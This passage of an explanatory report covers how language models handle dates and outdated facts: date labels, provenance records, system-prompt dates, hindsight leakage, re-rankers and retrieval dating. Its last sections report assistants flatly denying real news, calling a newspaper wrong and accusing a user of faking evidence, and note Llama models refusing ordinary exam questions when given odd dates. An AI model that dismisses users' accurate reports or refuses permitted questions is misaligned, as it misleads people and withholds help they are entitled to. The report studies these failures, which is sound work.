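Finally, someone has to choose which date label to give the model when it answers a question. A model trained on labels up to 2025 has never learned what "year: 2026" means, although Dhingra and colleagues' results suggest that labels a year or two past the training data can work for facts that stay the same. Using "year: 2025" instead would bring out the model's newest facts, but it would also lead the model to describe the 2026 opening as a future event. A question about the mayor in 2020 may need an earlier date.

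Fine-tuning a trained model toward a target year avoids relabeling the whole training collection, but it changes the model's default year without adding a way to choose among years.

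## Recording where training text came from and using the record

Suppose that in March 2021 the bridge's contractor issues a press release promising an opening in 2024. The same week, an engineer writes in a trade magazine that soft ground will delay the work until 2026. A date prefix would mark both texts "year: 2021", which would not help a model learn that contractors' dates tend to be optimistic.

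Provenance metadata is a record that a developer keeps with a document of its source, its dates and how the developer obtained it. It can show who made a claim and whether the page is a news report, a press release, a forecast or an archived copy of something older. If a newspaper later corrects an article, the record can link the two versions.

Most experiments have used only one item of provenance, the web address, because crawlers already store it for every page.

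### Training with the address in front of the text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models in two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's domain name in front of each document. They computed the loss only on the document itself, so the model never had to predict the domain name.
2. For the last 10%, they left the domain names out.

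The second stage matters because users rarely begin a question with a web address. A model trained with domain names throughout averaged 50.3 on ten general tests when the questions came without them, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. With the plain second stage, the average rose to 56.7.

These models had 1.6 billion weights and trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the domain names reduced the training text needed by a third. Models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion weights also improved, as did models trained on two other web collections. But the one-point improvement is modest. Half of it came from a single test, scores fell on three of the ten tests, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

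The meaning of the domain names did not matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced each name with a random code, the average was again 56.7. A model can evidently learn what a label stands for from the documents that share it, so an arbitrary code on every press release might work too.

A label can also change how the finished model answers. The model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the domain name of a trivia site came before the question, and 53.6% when the domain name was that of the message board 4chan. By analogy, a label for council minutes might lead the model to report what happened to the bridge, and one for press releases might lead it to repeat the plan, but none of the ten tests was designed to measure this.

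Only some labels speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that models trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary models trained on 100 billion, but that quality scores and topic or format labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained. A label with only four values, such as "report", "press release", "forecast" and "copy", might therefore not reduce the amount of text needed for training, but it could still be worth having if it keeps plans and outcomes apart.

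The closest experiment to that goal is *MAPLE* (2026), which trained models on news with web addresses and places attached. Including this information in training gave a modest but consistent benefit over supplying it only with the question. *MAPLE* suggests also attaching publication dates, to separate the competing answers to "Who is the president?"

### Why labels can hurt on short questions

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a drawback of metadata conditioning that general tests may not reveal. They used artificial languages, in which they knew exactly what each label meant. A program generated every sequence in five steps and chose between two sets of rules at each step, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The labels identified which rules the program had used.

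The researchers labeled none, one, three or all five of the steps, and showed the labels on a random half of the training sequences. They then gave each model the start of a new, unlabeled sequence and checked whether the model could finish it grammatically.

| Steps labeled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
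| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels failed almost completely. Given 25 or 50 tokens, those trained with one or three labels beat the model trained without labels by 2 to 7 points. Labeling all five steps never clearly helped.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a formula much like the mixture of years, except that a label j takes the place of the year:

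P(y | x) = Σ P(j | x) × P(y | x, j)

To continue a prompt, a model has to infer which label fits it, then predict what comes next in text of that kind. Labels in training make the prediction easier to learn, but they also give the model less practice at inferring the label. This matters only for short prompts, because long ones contain enough clues to make up for the lost practice.

Gao and colleagues usually lengthened their prompts by putting five worked examples before each test question, and they left domain names out of the final stage of training. Both choices may explain why they saw mostly gains. The grammar models were small, so their collapse to 0% is unlikely to carry over to a commercial assistant. Still, a developer who trains with provenance labels should test the model on short questions without examples, such as "When will the bridge open?"

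### Learning which sources to trust

A label would be more useful if it also taught the model how much to believe a document. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested this in two stages on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights.

In the first stage, the model trained on statements that gave famous people made-up aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about those aliases. Each statement began with one of two random six-character tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers (for example, that xyz was a queen), while those with the second never did.

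In the second stage, the model was trained on statements about new aliases, each again carrying one of the two tags, but no questions or answers. Nothing in this stage showed which statements were reliable. Yet the model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the first tag, which means it had learned more from the source that had proved reliable earlier.

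The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights and grew with size. The model did not distinguish between the tags when they were no guide to reliability. When they were right 95% of the time, it relied on the tag more than on whether the answers supported the statement. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a third, unfamiliar tag than on those with the trusted one, and this result remains unexplained.

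A model might learn to discount expired forecasts in the same way if they failed before the training data ended. Later reports would take the place of the questions and answers, and the model could learn from them that opening dates in contractors' press releases often turn out wrong. It might then give less weight to a similar announcement whose outcome nobody reported.

But "forecast" is a much weaker signal than the tags in the experiment. If most bridges open on schedule, a model that learned this would still lean toward 2024 for this bridge. A rating for the whole newspaper would not help much either. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a source's credibility depends on the claim. A newspaper that reports last night's council vote accurately may be no better than other sources at predicting construction schedules.

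Expired forecasts are harder to handle, because a label attached during training cannot mark the forecast of a 2026 opening as expired when the forecast's target date falls after the training data end. The model would have to store the target date and compare it with the date of the query.

That comparison may be the most realistic use of a record. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) added several kinds of metadata to documents in a prompt. Models used periods of validity, such as "valid from 2012 to 2023", without being told to. They used source information in 0% of cases on their own and 3% when told to. The study suggests this is because predicting text often requires comparing dates but rarely requires judging a source, though this is still a hypothesis because it rests on only three kinds of metadata. *The SMeL Test* (2025) also found that models struggle to discount unreliable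 sources, and suggests that more capable models trained with document metadata could learn to do better.

### A record for the bridge article

The table shows how a developer might describe the newspaper's 2021 article in December 2025. The article includes the sentence the newspaper added in 2023 about the postponement.

| Field | Entry | Who could fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Local newspaper's website | Crawler |
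| Document type | News report, partly copied from a city press release | Labeling model |
| Writing date | March 15, 2021, from the web address; no later than June 2021, the first archive capture | Extraction program and archive |
| Later changes | One sentence added between captures in January and November 2023 | Program that compares captures |
| Crawl date | May 2025 | Crawler |
| First claim | Forecast by the city: the bridge will open in 2024 | Labeling model |
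| Target date | 2024 | Labeling model |
| Outcome | Did not happen; the city postponed the opening in 2023 | Person or search program |
| Second claim | Forecast by the city, added in 2023: the bridge will open in 2026 | Labeling model |
| Target date | 2026 | Labeling model |
| Outcome | Not yet settled | Person or search program |
| Outcomes last checked | December 2025 | Whoever checked them |

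The two claims need separate entries because they have different writing dates, target dates and outcomes. The last row is essential because "not yet settled" is a claim about the present, and without a date it would become as misleading as the forecast it describes.

The crawler's fields cost almost nothing. Comparing captures is also cheap, provided that an archive has visited the page more than once.

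Labeling documents with a model takes more computing time, but the amount is manageable. *propella-1* (2026) introduced small models that label a document with many properties at once, at 27 documents per second on an H100 graphics processor, or about 10 processor-hours per million documents. Idahl and colleagues used the same family of models on the 122 million documents in their German dataset and needed about 2,000 processor-hours, or 16 per million. The models' 18 properties include the type of content and whether it is time-sensitive, but not the writing date, the target date or whether a particular sentence is a forecast.

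The outcome field takes by far the most work to fill in. At five minutes per forecast, a person would need more than 83,000 hours to find out whether a million forecasts came true.

### How automatic labels fail

The published accuracy of the *propella-1* labels measures their agreement with labels from Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model. If both models mistake "Bridge, 400 m, 2024" for a completed project, the label still counts as correct.

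Even an accurate labeler can produce a poor set of labels when forecasts are rare. Suppose 5% of documents consist mainly of forecasts, and the labeler recognizes 90% of these but wrongly labels 5% of other documents as forecasts. Of 1,000 documents, it would correctly label 45 as forecasts and wrongly label about 48, so over half of its forecast labels would be wrong.

Outcome labels can also be out of date, because a labeling model that answers from memory has its own training cutoff. In 2026, it may label the bridge as still under construction after the bridge has opened, and the developer would then train a new model on that outdated label. The labeler therefore has to search for recent reports, but there may be none for a project that was quietly cancelled.

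A model can also depend too heavily on labels that are usually right. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions with an annotation that marked an option as correct. The more reliable the annotation was in training, the more the models followed it instead of solving the problem. A model trained on accurate outcome labels might likewise follow a wrong one, even when the article beneath it reported the opposite.

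A warning label does not guarantee that a model will ignore a claim. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested prompts that included a prediction of the right answer and stated how reliable the predictor was. A Gemma model and a Qwen model both shifted substantially toward the prediction even when the stated reliability was 0%, and they shifted more at 1% than at 5%. The study tested prompts, not training data, but it suggests that a date labeled "this forecast failed" in training text might still partly influence a model.

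### What developers have to disclose

The main legal requirement is in the European Union's AI Act, which obliges companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The obligation took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

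The template includes a question about when a developer collected its training text, but none about when the text was written. The table compares the template with OpenAI's completed summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and with the documentation of Idahl and colleagues' open dataset.

| Item | Template | GPT-6 Astra | Open German dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest collection date | Month and year | "Some data" no later than August 6, 2026 | June 2025 |
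| Period of web crawling | First and last month | About March 2013 to May 2026 | October 2012 to June 2025 |
| Websites | Top 10% of domain names by amount of text | Categories, such as "legal and government resources" | Addresses for every text |
| Writing dates | Not requested | None | None, but capture times for every text |
| Changed versions of a page | Not requested | None | Linked |

Text crawled over thirteen years could be almost any mix of old and new. The other dates for GPT-6 Astra are hard to reconcile with its reported cutoff of April 2026, because crawling continued into May and, according to the summary, some data dates from as late as August. The later material may have come from training after pretraining, but this is unclear from the summary.

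The summary also lists text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the training data. Even an accurate writing date would not show how current the information in such text is. If one of these models wrote a text in 2026 without newer sources in its prompt, the text's information about the world ends at the model's own cutoff. A good record would therefore include the name and cutoff of any model that wrote the text.

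Compliance started very low but has improved. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to grade, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker using the same method, had found 80 summaries, and another 46 models apparently lacked one. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. For GPT-5.5, the lab noted that OpenAI had not given an exact date for the latest data.

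Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. But stricter enforcement would not make these summaries useful for finding stale forecasts. Blankvoort and colleagues grade summaries on 242 items derived from the template, so a summary could earn an A+ without giving the date any of the text was written. At best, an outsider could learn that the local newspaper's website was a major source, but not whether the model had trained on the 2021 announcement, the 2023 postponement or both.

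The European Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and left out details of individual works to protect trade secrets. The template could still include the estimated share of text written in each year without revealing individual works. This would show how old the training text is, but not how many of its forecasts had failed.

An open dataset allows a much closer check. With Idahl and colleagues' records, an outsider could retrieve the documents, search them for sentences such as "will open in 2024", and use the date of the earliest capture as the latest date someone could have written each one. Links between versions would show whether the page later changed. The outsider would still have to look up the outcomes, which the dataset might not include if nobody updated the page. Some open collections don't allow even this check. German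 Commons, another large German dataset, does not include web addresses, so a researcher who found the bridge forecast there could not use its address to look for a later version.

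## Telling a model the date and giving it dated documents when it answers

Date labels and source records help only if the developer adds them before training. Once the weights are fixed, any correction has to go in the prompt. A company can put today's date in the system prompt, a user can put a year in the question, and a program can look up newer documents and add them.

A date in the system prompt shows when the user is asking. A year in the question specifies the period they are asking about, and can bring out a newer fact the model has already learned. Neither adds facts about the city, so the model can learn of the bridge's opening only from a document.

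Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model can correctly repeat the date in its system prompt and still use the wrong tense. The date is still useful for searching, because without it a model may add the wrong year to its web searches and find mostly old announcements of the bridge.

### Side effects of a date in the system prompt

Many open models come with a template, code that puts each message into the format the model expects. Some templates insert today's date automatically. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured how the inserted date affects answers to questions that have nothing to do with dates.

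The experiment tested six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on four benchmarks: exam questions, math word problems, programming tasks and exercises in following precise instructions. The models always chose the most probable next word, so repeating a test with the same date gave identical answers, and any difference between runs with different dates came from the date.

For each of the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, the researchers compared the model's answers to 96 questions under nine dates from 2024 to 2026. Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of the answers, or about six, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The median change in the score was only 2.3 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If four answers become wrong and two become right, for example, the score falls by only two questions.

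Moving the date by a single day changed 4.3% of the answers, and changing the number of questions the computer processed at once changed 4.2%. The models were probably so close to evenly split on some questions that any small disturbance could change their answers, rather than reasoning about the calendar.

Telling a model today's date is therefore a fairly low-risk fix for a company. None of the tested dates from 2024 to 2026 lowered a model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, though a test of 96 questions could miss a small loss. The side effects are a bigger problem for researchers. In the worst case, GPT-OSS-20B scored 49.0% with one date and 72.9% with another on the same instruction-following exercises. None of the eleven widely used testing programs that Zahran and colleagues examined holds the date constant by default. Holding it constant, or at least recording it, would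 help anyone who tracks a model's answers from month to month, because part of any change may otherwise come from the date line itself.

### Why a date can provoke refusals

Zahran and colleagues also searched about 3.7 million dates, including impossible ones such as February 31, for those that changed each model's output most. Only two models, both from Meta's Llama 3 family, lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. On exam questions, Llama 3.2 3B lost 18.8 points with a date in 1941, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points with a date in 3846.

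Both models' templates state, just above the current date, that their knowledge ends in December 2023. A current date in 1941 contradicts that cutoff. Llama 3.2 3B often refused to answer, and refusals accounted for 61% of the answers that went from right to wrong on the exam questions and the instruction-following exercises. Moving the stated cutoff to before the false date eliminated most of the drop in scores.

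But the contradiction is only part of the explanation. Moving the stated cutoff to the year 3000 keeps the contradiction, yet it also removed 40% to 61% of the loss. The date in 3846 comes after the cutoff, so there is no contradiction. The other four models' templates also state a cutoff, but earlier dates didn't make those models refuse benchmark questions. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, the year alone did little harm. With the day held at July 14, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered its score on exam questions or math problems by more than 5.2 points.

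An ordinary clock failure therefore seems unlikely to cause such a collapse. When the researchers used January 1, 1970, which a misconfigured computer might supply, the models' scores moved about as much as they did with random dates. A developer who states both a cutoff and a current date should still check that the current date is later than the cutoff.

### When later knowledge leaks into an earlier date

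Users sometimes want an answer as of a past date. An economist might ask a model to forecast inflation as if it were 2021, to test how well it forecasts. In the bridge example, a user might write, "Assume it is June 2022. When will the bridge open?" The answer should be 2024, which was the plan at the time. If the model answers 2026, it has used the 2023 postponement. Most people would find that answer more useful, but it spoils a test of forecasting because the model gets credit for hindsight.

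*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leakage happens. One of its four tasks asked models for the exact dates of about 300 unpredictable events from 2007 to 2022, telling them to assume that it was a week, a month or a year before the event. The task counted only events that a model could date correctly without this restriction, because the others couldn't reveal a leak. Any correct date counted as a leak. The table gives the leakage rates for three ways of asking.

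| Model | Plain request, 1 year before | Plain request, 1 week before | Told not to use later information, 1 week before | Asked to check its own answer, 1 week before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 67.3% | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.9% | 60.3% | 26.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.1% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 20.0% |

Models leaked more when the assumed date was close to the event, perhaps because their information about when things happened is imprecise. The dataset may also contain some errors. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model must say when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, as of January 28, 2012. The ship had run aground on January 13, so a correct answer wouldn't be a leak.

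Leakage was harder to control in open-ended requests. When the researchers asked for notable computer science papers published before a given date, GPT-4o's leakage rate was at least 80% with every kind of prompt, and no prompt brought any model below 38%.

Measured leakage can also fall because a model's forecasts get worse. In a test of forecasting share prices a year ahead, Liu and colleagues counted a forecast as leaked if it came within 3% of the true price. An explicit instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage rate from 87% to 7%. But the average gap between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to $491, so many of the new forecasts were probably useless.

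Newer models still leak knowledge from after the date they are told to assume. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on an extended version of the questions about events. When the assumed date was one day before the event, they leaked 50%, 48% and 44% of the time, respectively. When it was 30 days before, the rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 7% and 5%, while Gemini's stayed at 41%.

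The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both are meant to set the same limit. Putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after.

### Giving economic forecasts a fake date

It is harder to detect hindsight in a forecast than in an answer about a shipwreck, because a good forecast may simply be good. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from the Bank of Russia, found a neat way around this:

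1. Give the model the US interest rate, economic growth and inflation for a real date, and ask for a forecast one year ahead.
2. Tell it to use no knowledge from the last three years before that date or from any later time, except the figures in the prompt.
3. Repeat the request with the same figures and the same knowledge limit, but say that today is February 15, 2030.
4. Collect 100 forecasts for each of the two dates and compare their distributions.

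A model that obeys the instruction has the same information in both cases, so the two distributions should match. Eliseev and Seleznev ran the test on three open models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) for 80 dates from May 2005 to February 2025. Every model failed the test for all three economic variables.

The largest differences came around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic in 2020. In November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. When the prompt gave the real date, the models usually treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower values for all three variables. When the prompt said 2030, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation. With the figures for May 2021, they forecast faster growth under the real date because they identified the recovery from the pandemic.

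One explanation is that "Today is November 15, 2008" makes text from and about 2008 more relevant, as a year in a question does, even though the prompt also instructs the model to ignore everything after November 2005. In these tests, the instruction didn't fully cancel the effect of the date.

Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that a model could fail for reasons other than hindsight. It might misread the instruction and take the stated "today" as the knowledge limit, or react to the date for some unrelated reason. To check this, they set the knowledge limit at August 2025 and varied "today" up to 2035. The forecasts shifted somewhat, but usually much less than in the main test.

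A second version of the test set the knowledge limit to the real forecast date, which removes the first ambiguity. The models failed again, but this version can't separate hindsight from legitimate knowledge of conditions at the time. The clearest evidence of hindsight is one answer in which Qwen3, asked for an inflation forecast as of August 15, 2008, mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Such open references to later events were rare in the answers Eliseev and Seleznev read by hand.

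### Training a model to separate plans from outcomes

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* also describes a training method for this problem. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a question, a date limit and another model's answer. GPT-5.4 wrote a short critique explaining which claims nobody could have known by that date, then judged the answer right or wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to produce these critiques. After training, the models answered questions without writing a critique first.

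For encyclopedia-style facts, GPT-5.4's instructions included the scoring rule described earlier, under which an answer may say that an event after the date limit "was scheduled" but not that it "has happened".

One training example concerns the Tokyo Olympics as of January 1, 2020. The answer under review included the claim that the torch relay "began on March 26, 2020". GPT-5.4 marked this as wrong because in January the relay was only scheduled to begin that day, but the critique missed that the relay did not begin on March 26. The organizers had postponed the Games two days earlier, and the relay started a year late. The answer made the forecast-to-fact error by reporting a failed plan as something that happened.

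The table shows leakage before and after training, and for a comparison model trained on correct answers instead of critiques. The questions about events used dates 1, 14 and 30 days before each event.

| Model and task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, dates of events | 76.75% | 35.50% | 0.75% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, dates of events | 69.80% | 20.75% | 5.80% |
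| Qwen2.5 7B, encyclopedia facts | 21.82% | 20.79% | 14.04% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, encyclopedia facts | 23.34% | 16.32% | 11.76% |

The near-perfect result for dates of events is less impressive than it looks, because every event in that test came after the date limit and a model that always replied "I don't know" would score zero leakage. The encyclopedia results are more convincing because the share of claims supported by information from before the limit also rose, from 61.67% to 66.24% for the smaller model and from 69.49% to 73.81% for the larger one. When the researchers replaced the critiques of timing with general critiques of accuracy, the smaller model's leakage stayed at 22.01%, so the attention to dates seems to matter.

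The method trains a model to hold back facts it knows, whereas a model asked about the bridge in December 2026 doesn't know whether it opened. Learning to write "was scheduled to open" until there is evidence of an opening should help in that case too, but the experiment didn't test questions about events after the training data ends.

### Finding the newer document

Retrieval can supply the missing outcome if the assistant searches. A program first picks pages that resemble the question. Often a second program, called a re-ranker, puts them in order, and the model reads only the top few.

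How closely a page matches a question is a poor guide to whether the page is current. A 2021 press release headed "When will the new bridge open?" closely matches a user's question about the opening, even after the plan has failed. If the bridge does open, the news report may be mostly about the ribbon, the crowd and the first driver across, and so match the question less closely.

*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether re-rankers can find the newer version of a fact. Its 7,316 questions were about the latest state of facts that had changed since 2020, such as who coaches a football team. For each question, a re-ranker had to order one correct passage and 50 wrong ones. Some of the wrong passages were outdated, while others were current but didn't contain the answer. The question and every passage had a timestamp.

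The main score, mean average precision, is simple here because each question has only one correct passage:

score = 100 × the average of (1 / rank of the correct passage)

A re-ranker that always puts the correct passage first scores 100, and one that always puts it second scores 50. The 19 re-rankers scored between 24 and 66 on questions that explicitly asked for the most recent fact. The best, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, fell from 66.29 to 58.54 when the wording only implied that the most recent fact was needed, as in "Who is handling the head coaching duties?" Some others scored higher with the implied wording.

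Between 84% and 98% of the wrong passages that re-rankers placed above the correct one were outdated. An and colleagues conclude that re-rankers favor detailed old text over current text. This conclusion is plausible, but the percentage depends on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated to begin with. If most were, a random ordering would also produce a high figure. The low overall scores are better evidence of the problem.

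An and colleagues used an automated search to rewrite the instructions for Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which raised the model's score on changing facts from 62.41 to 79.20. Its score on facts that don't depend on recency fell only slightly, from 60.93 to 59.41. A simpler method, which adds a bonus for recent documents, reached 77.79 on changing facts but dropped to 40.32 on the others. A search system shouldn't always rank the newest page first, because the best source on a 2020 council vote may well be from 2020.

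### When the document has the wrong date

The timestamps in *FRESCO* record when each version of a page was written. A search program may instead have only the date it collected a page, and that date can mislead the model even if the correct one appears beside it.

In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, along with the date of each version and the date a program had supposedly collected it. In one example, the older version lists a hockey player's team as the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one lists the Boston Bruins. The question is about a day after the newer version appeared, so the answer should be the Bruins.

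The researchers then swapped the collection dates, leaving the text and version dates unchanged. In one arrangement, the newer version's collection date was the day in the question and the older version's was the day after. The other arrangement reversed these dates.

In five open models, giving the older version the matching date reduced the share of answers that agreed with the newer version by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. The share fell from 77.1% to 28.3% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 51.0% to 3.7% for Phi-4. Agreement with the older version rose by about as much, so the models were choosing the outdated answer.

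The result held up in further tests. On a separate set of 128 pages, the models still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points when told not to choose by collection time. When the researchers used invented records, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, the losses exceeded 90 points. Swapping dates that were months away from the day in the question had little effect. The models seem to pick a document with a collection date at or near the one in the question and treat it as the relevant one.

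This could happen if a search program fetched an old copy of the bridge announcement today but used a copy of the opening report that it stored yesterday. Oh and colleagues tested that pattern too, and the five models lost 29.0 to 39.6 points.

More capable systems handled the dates much better. Letting Qwen3.5 reason before answering reduced its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages. On the invented records, Claude lost 14.1 points at its low-effort setting, but mostly because its longer answers didn't match the expected wording exactly. Nearly all of them still included the newer answer. The problem is therefore serious for people who build search tools on smaller open models, but less so for users of the leading assistants.

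A model can also accept an outdated document even when the document is correctly dated. *Time Present and Time Past* tested nine models on Bangladeshi customs rules, where each amendment replaces an earlier rule from a stated day. Accuracy reached only 26.7% when the models had to recognize that a supplied version did not apply to the date in question. The models also made the opposite mistake, often keeping a confident answer from memory when the supplied text contradicted it. Retrieval can therefore make an answer worse. For example, a model that had learned of the bridge's postponement to 2026 might answer 2024 after reading the press release.

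### The bridge question with and without dates

Suppose a user asks in December 2026, "Can I drive across the river?" The search program finds two pages. A press release from March 2021 reads, "The new bridge will open in 2024." A news report from September 2026 reads, "Drivers crossed the new bridge for the first time on Saturday." The table shows what a careful reader could conclude from different prompts and which mistake a model might make. It is an illustration, not an experimental result.

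| Text in the prompt | What a careful reader could conclude | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, no dates | The city planned to open the bridge in 2024. | "Not yet. It opens in 2024." |
| Press release and today's date | The planned year has passed, but the outcome is unknown. | "Yes, it opened in 2024." |
| Both pages, no dates | The bridge has opened, at some unknown time. | "Yes, it opened in 2024." |
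| Both pages with collection dates only | The bridge has opened, but the dates don't show when. | "Not yet", if the press release was collected today |
| Both pages with writing dates, and today's date | The 2024 plan failed, and the bridge opened in September 2026. | Missing a closure since September |

In the second row, the model answers the question about driving correctly, but bases its answer on a false belief about the opening. A test that checked only for "yes" would count it as correct. A better answer would be that the city planned a 2024 opening but the search found no report of one. The program could then search again for "first drivers cross new bridge" or "bridge postponed", since a search for the opening date tends to return more announcements.

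In the third row, the wording alone is enough to answer the main question, because a bridge that has opened doesn't go back to being planned. It's harder to tell who the mayor is, because one page names the old mayor and another names the new one, both in the present tense, and the wording doesn't show which page came first. A model given those two pages needs to know when each was written.

When two pages are known to be versions of the same document, a program can choose between them before the model reads either. Oh and colleagues tried this, supplying only the latest version available on the day in the question. For questions about the earlier of two dates, agreement with the correct version was 15.0 to 30.9 points higher than when they supplied both versions without collection dates. But in the bridge example, the press release and the news report come from different websites and share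 no version history, so the program would have to rely on the date each page was written.

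## What this does to the truthfulness of assistants

In December 2026, a model whose training data end in 2025 can mislead people about the river in three ways. Someone asks when the bridge opened, and the model answers "2024", which was never true. Someone else asks how to get across, and the model says the ferry is the only way, which was true in 2025 but isn't now. A third user mentions driving over the new bridge that morning, and the model replies that it hasn't opened yet and that the user must be confusing it with another bridge.

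The first answer is an ordinary false statement. The second presents a past state as current, and nothing in its wording prompts the user to check. The third denies something the user has correctly reported, so the user may come to doubt it.

### A workplace limit without a date

Pęzik and colleagues found an example of the second kind while testing Llama 3.1 70B. They asked indirectly whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed intervention. The model answered from US workplace standards, which set higher thresholds, and gave no sign that its information might be old. EU rules had set the limit at 15 micrograms in February 2024.

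According to the news test, Llama 3.1's knowledge ends around October 2023, so the model probably never saw the new rule. It could still have given the name and date of the standard it was using.

The example is weaker than it looks because it compares the rules of two jurisdictions. A factory in Ohio doesn't have to follow the EU limit, and Pęzik and colleagues don't show that the United States had replaced its own standard. The answer may have been current for American workers, though for European workers it was the wrong law as well as an old one.

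The question also contained no word like "now" or "latest", so an assistant that searches only when a question seems to ask for recent information would probably have answered it from memory too.

### Denials of real news

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. That morning, WIRED asked several assistants about the capture for its article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Claude first answered that no such thing had happened as of its training cutoff, then searched the web and corrected itself. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT then suggested sensational headlines or social media misinformation might have confused the user.

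The error WIRED got from ChatGPT is more likely to have come from routing, the automatic decision about whether a question needs a search, than from the model's September 2024 cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. The comparison rests on very few queries, but Claude's correction shows that a search could already find the news on the first morning.

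Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, also denied the capture. A spokesperson told WIRED that its system had marked the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this led the system to use less computing power for the answer, which may therefore have come from old data.

Such denials continued after the first hours. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 on January 6 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize. She had won it the previous October, but ChatGPT replied that she had received only the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, in 2024. When Earp pasted in a sentence from the New York Times that mentioned her Nobel, ChatGPT called the newspaper "factually wrong" and recommended a correction. Machado had indeed won the Sakharov Prize, so the model had a true older fact that seemed to show the newer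 report was a mistake. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026), a blog post from April 2026, presents a long conversation in which ChatGPT still denied that Maduro had been captured and that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York.

BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, describes what happened when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. He then realized that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. When he turned it on, the model found the same news, accepted the date and apologized.

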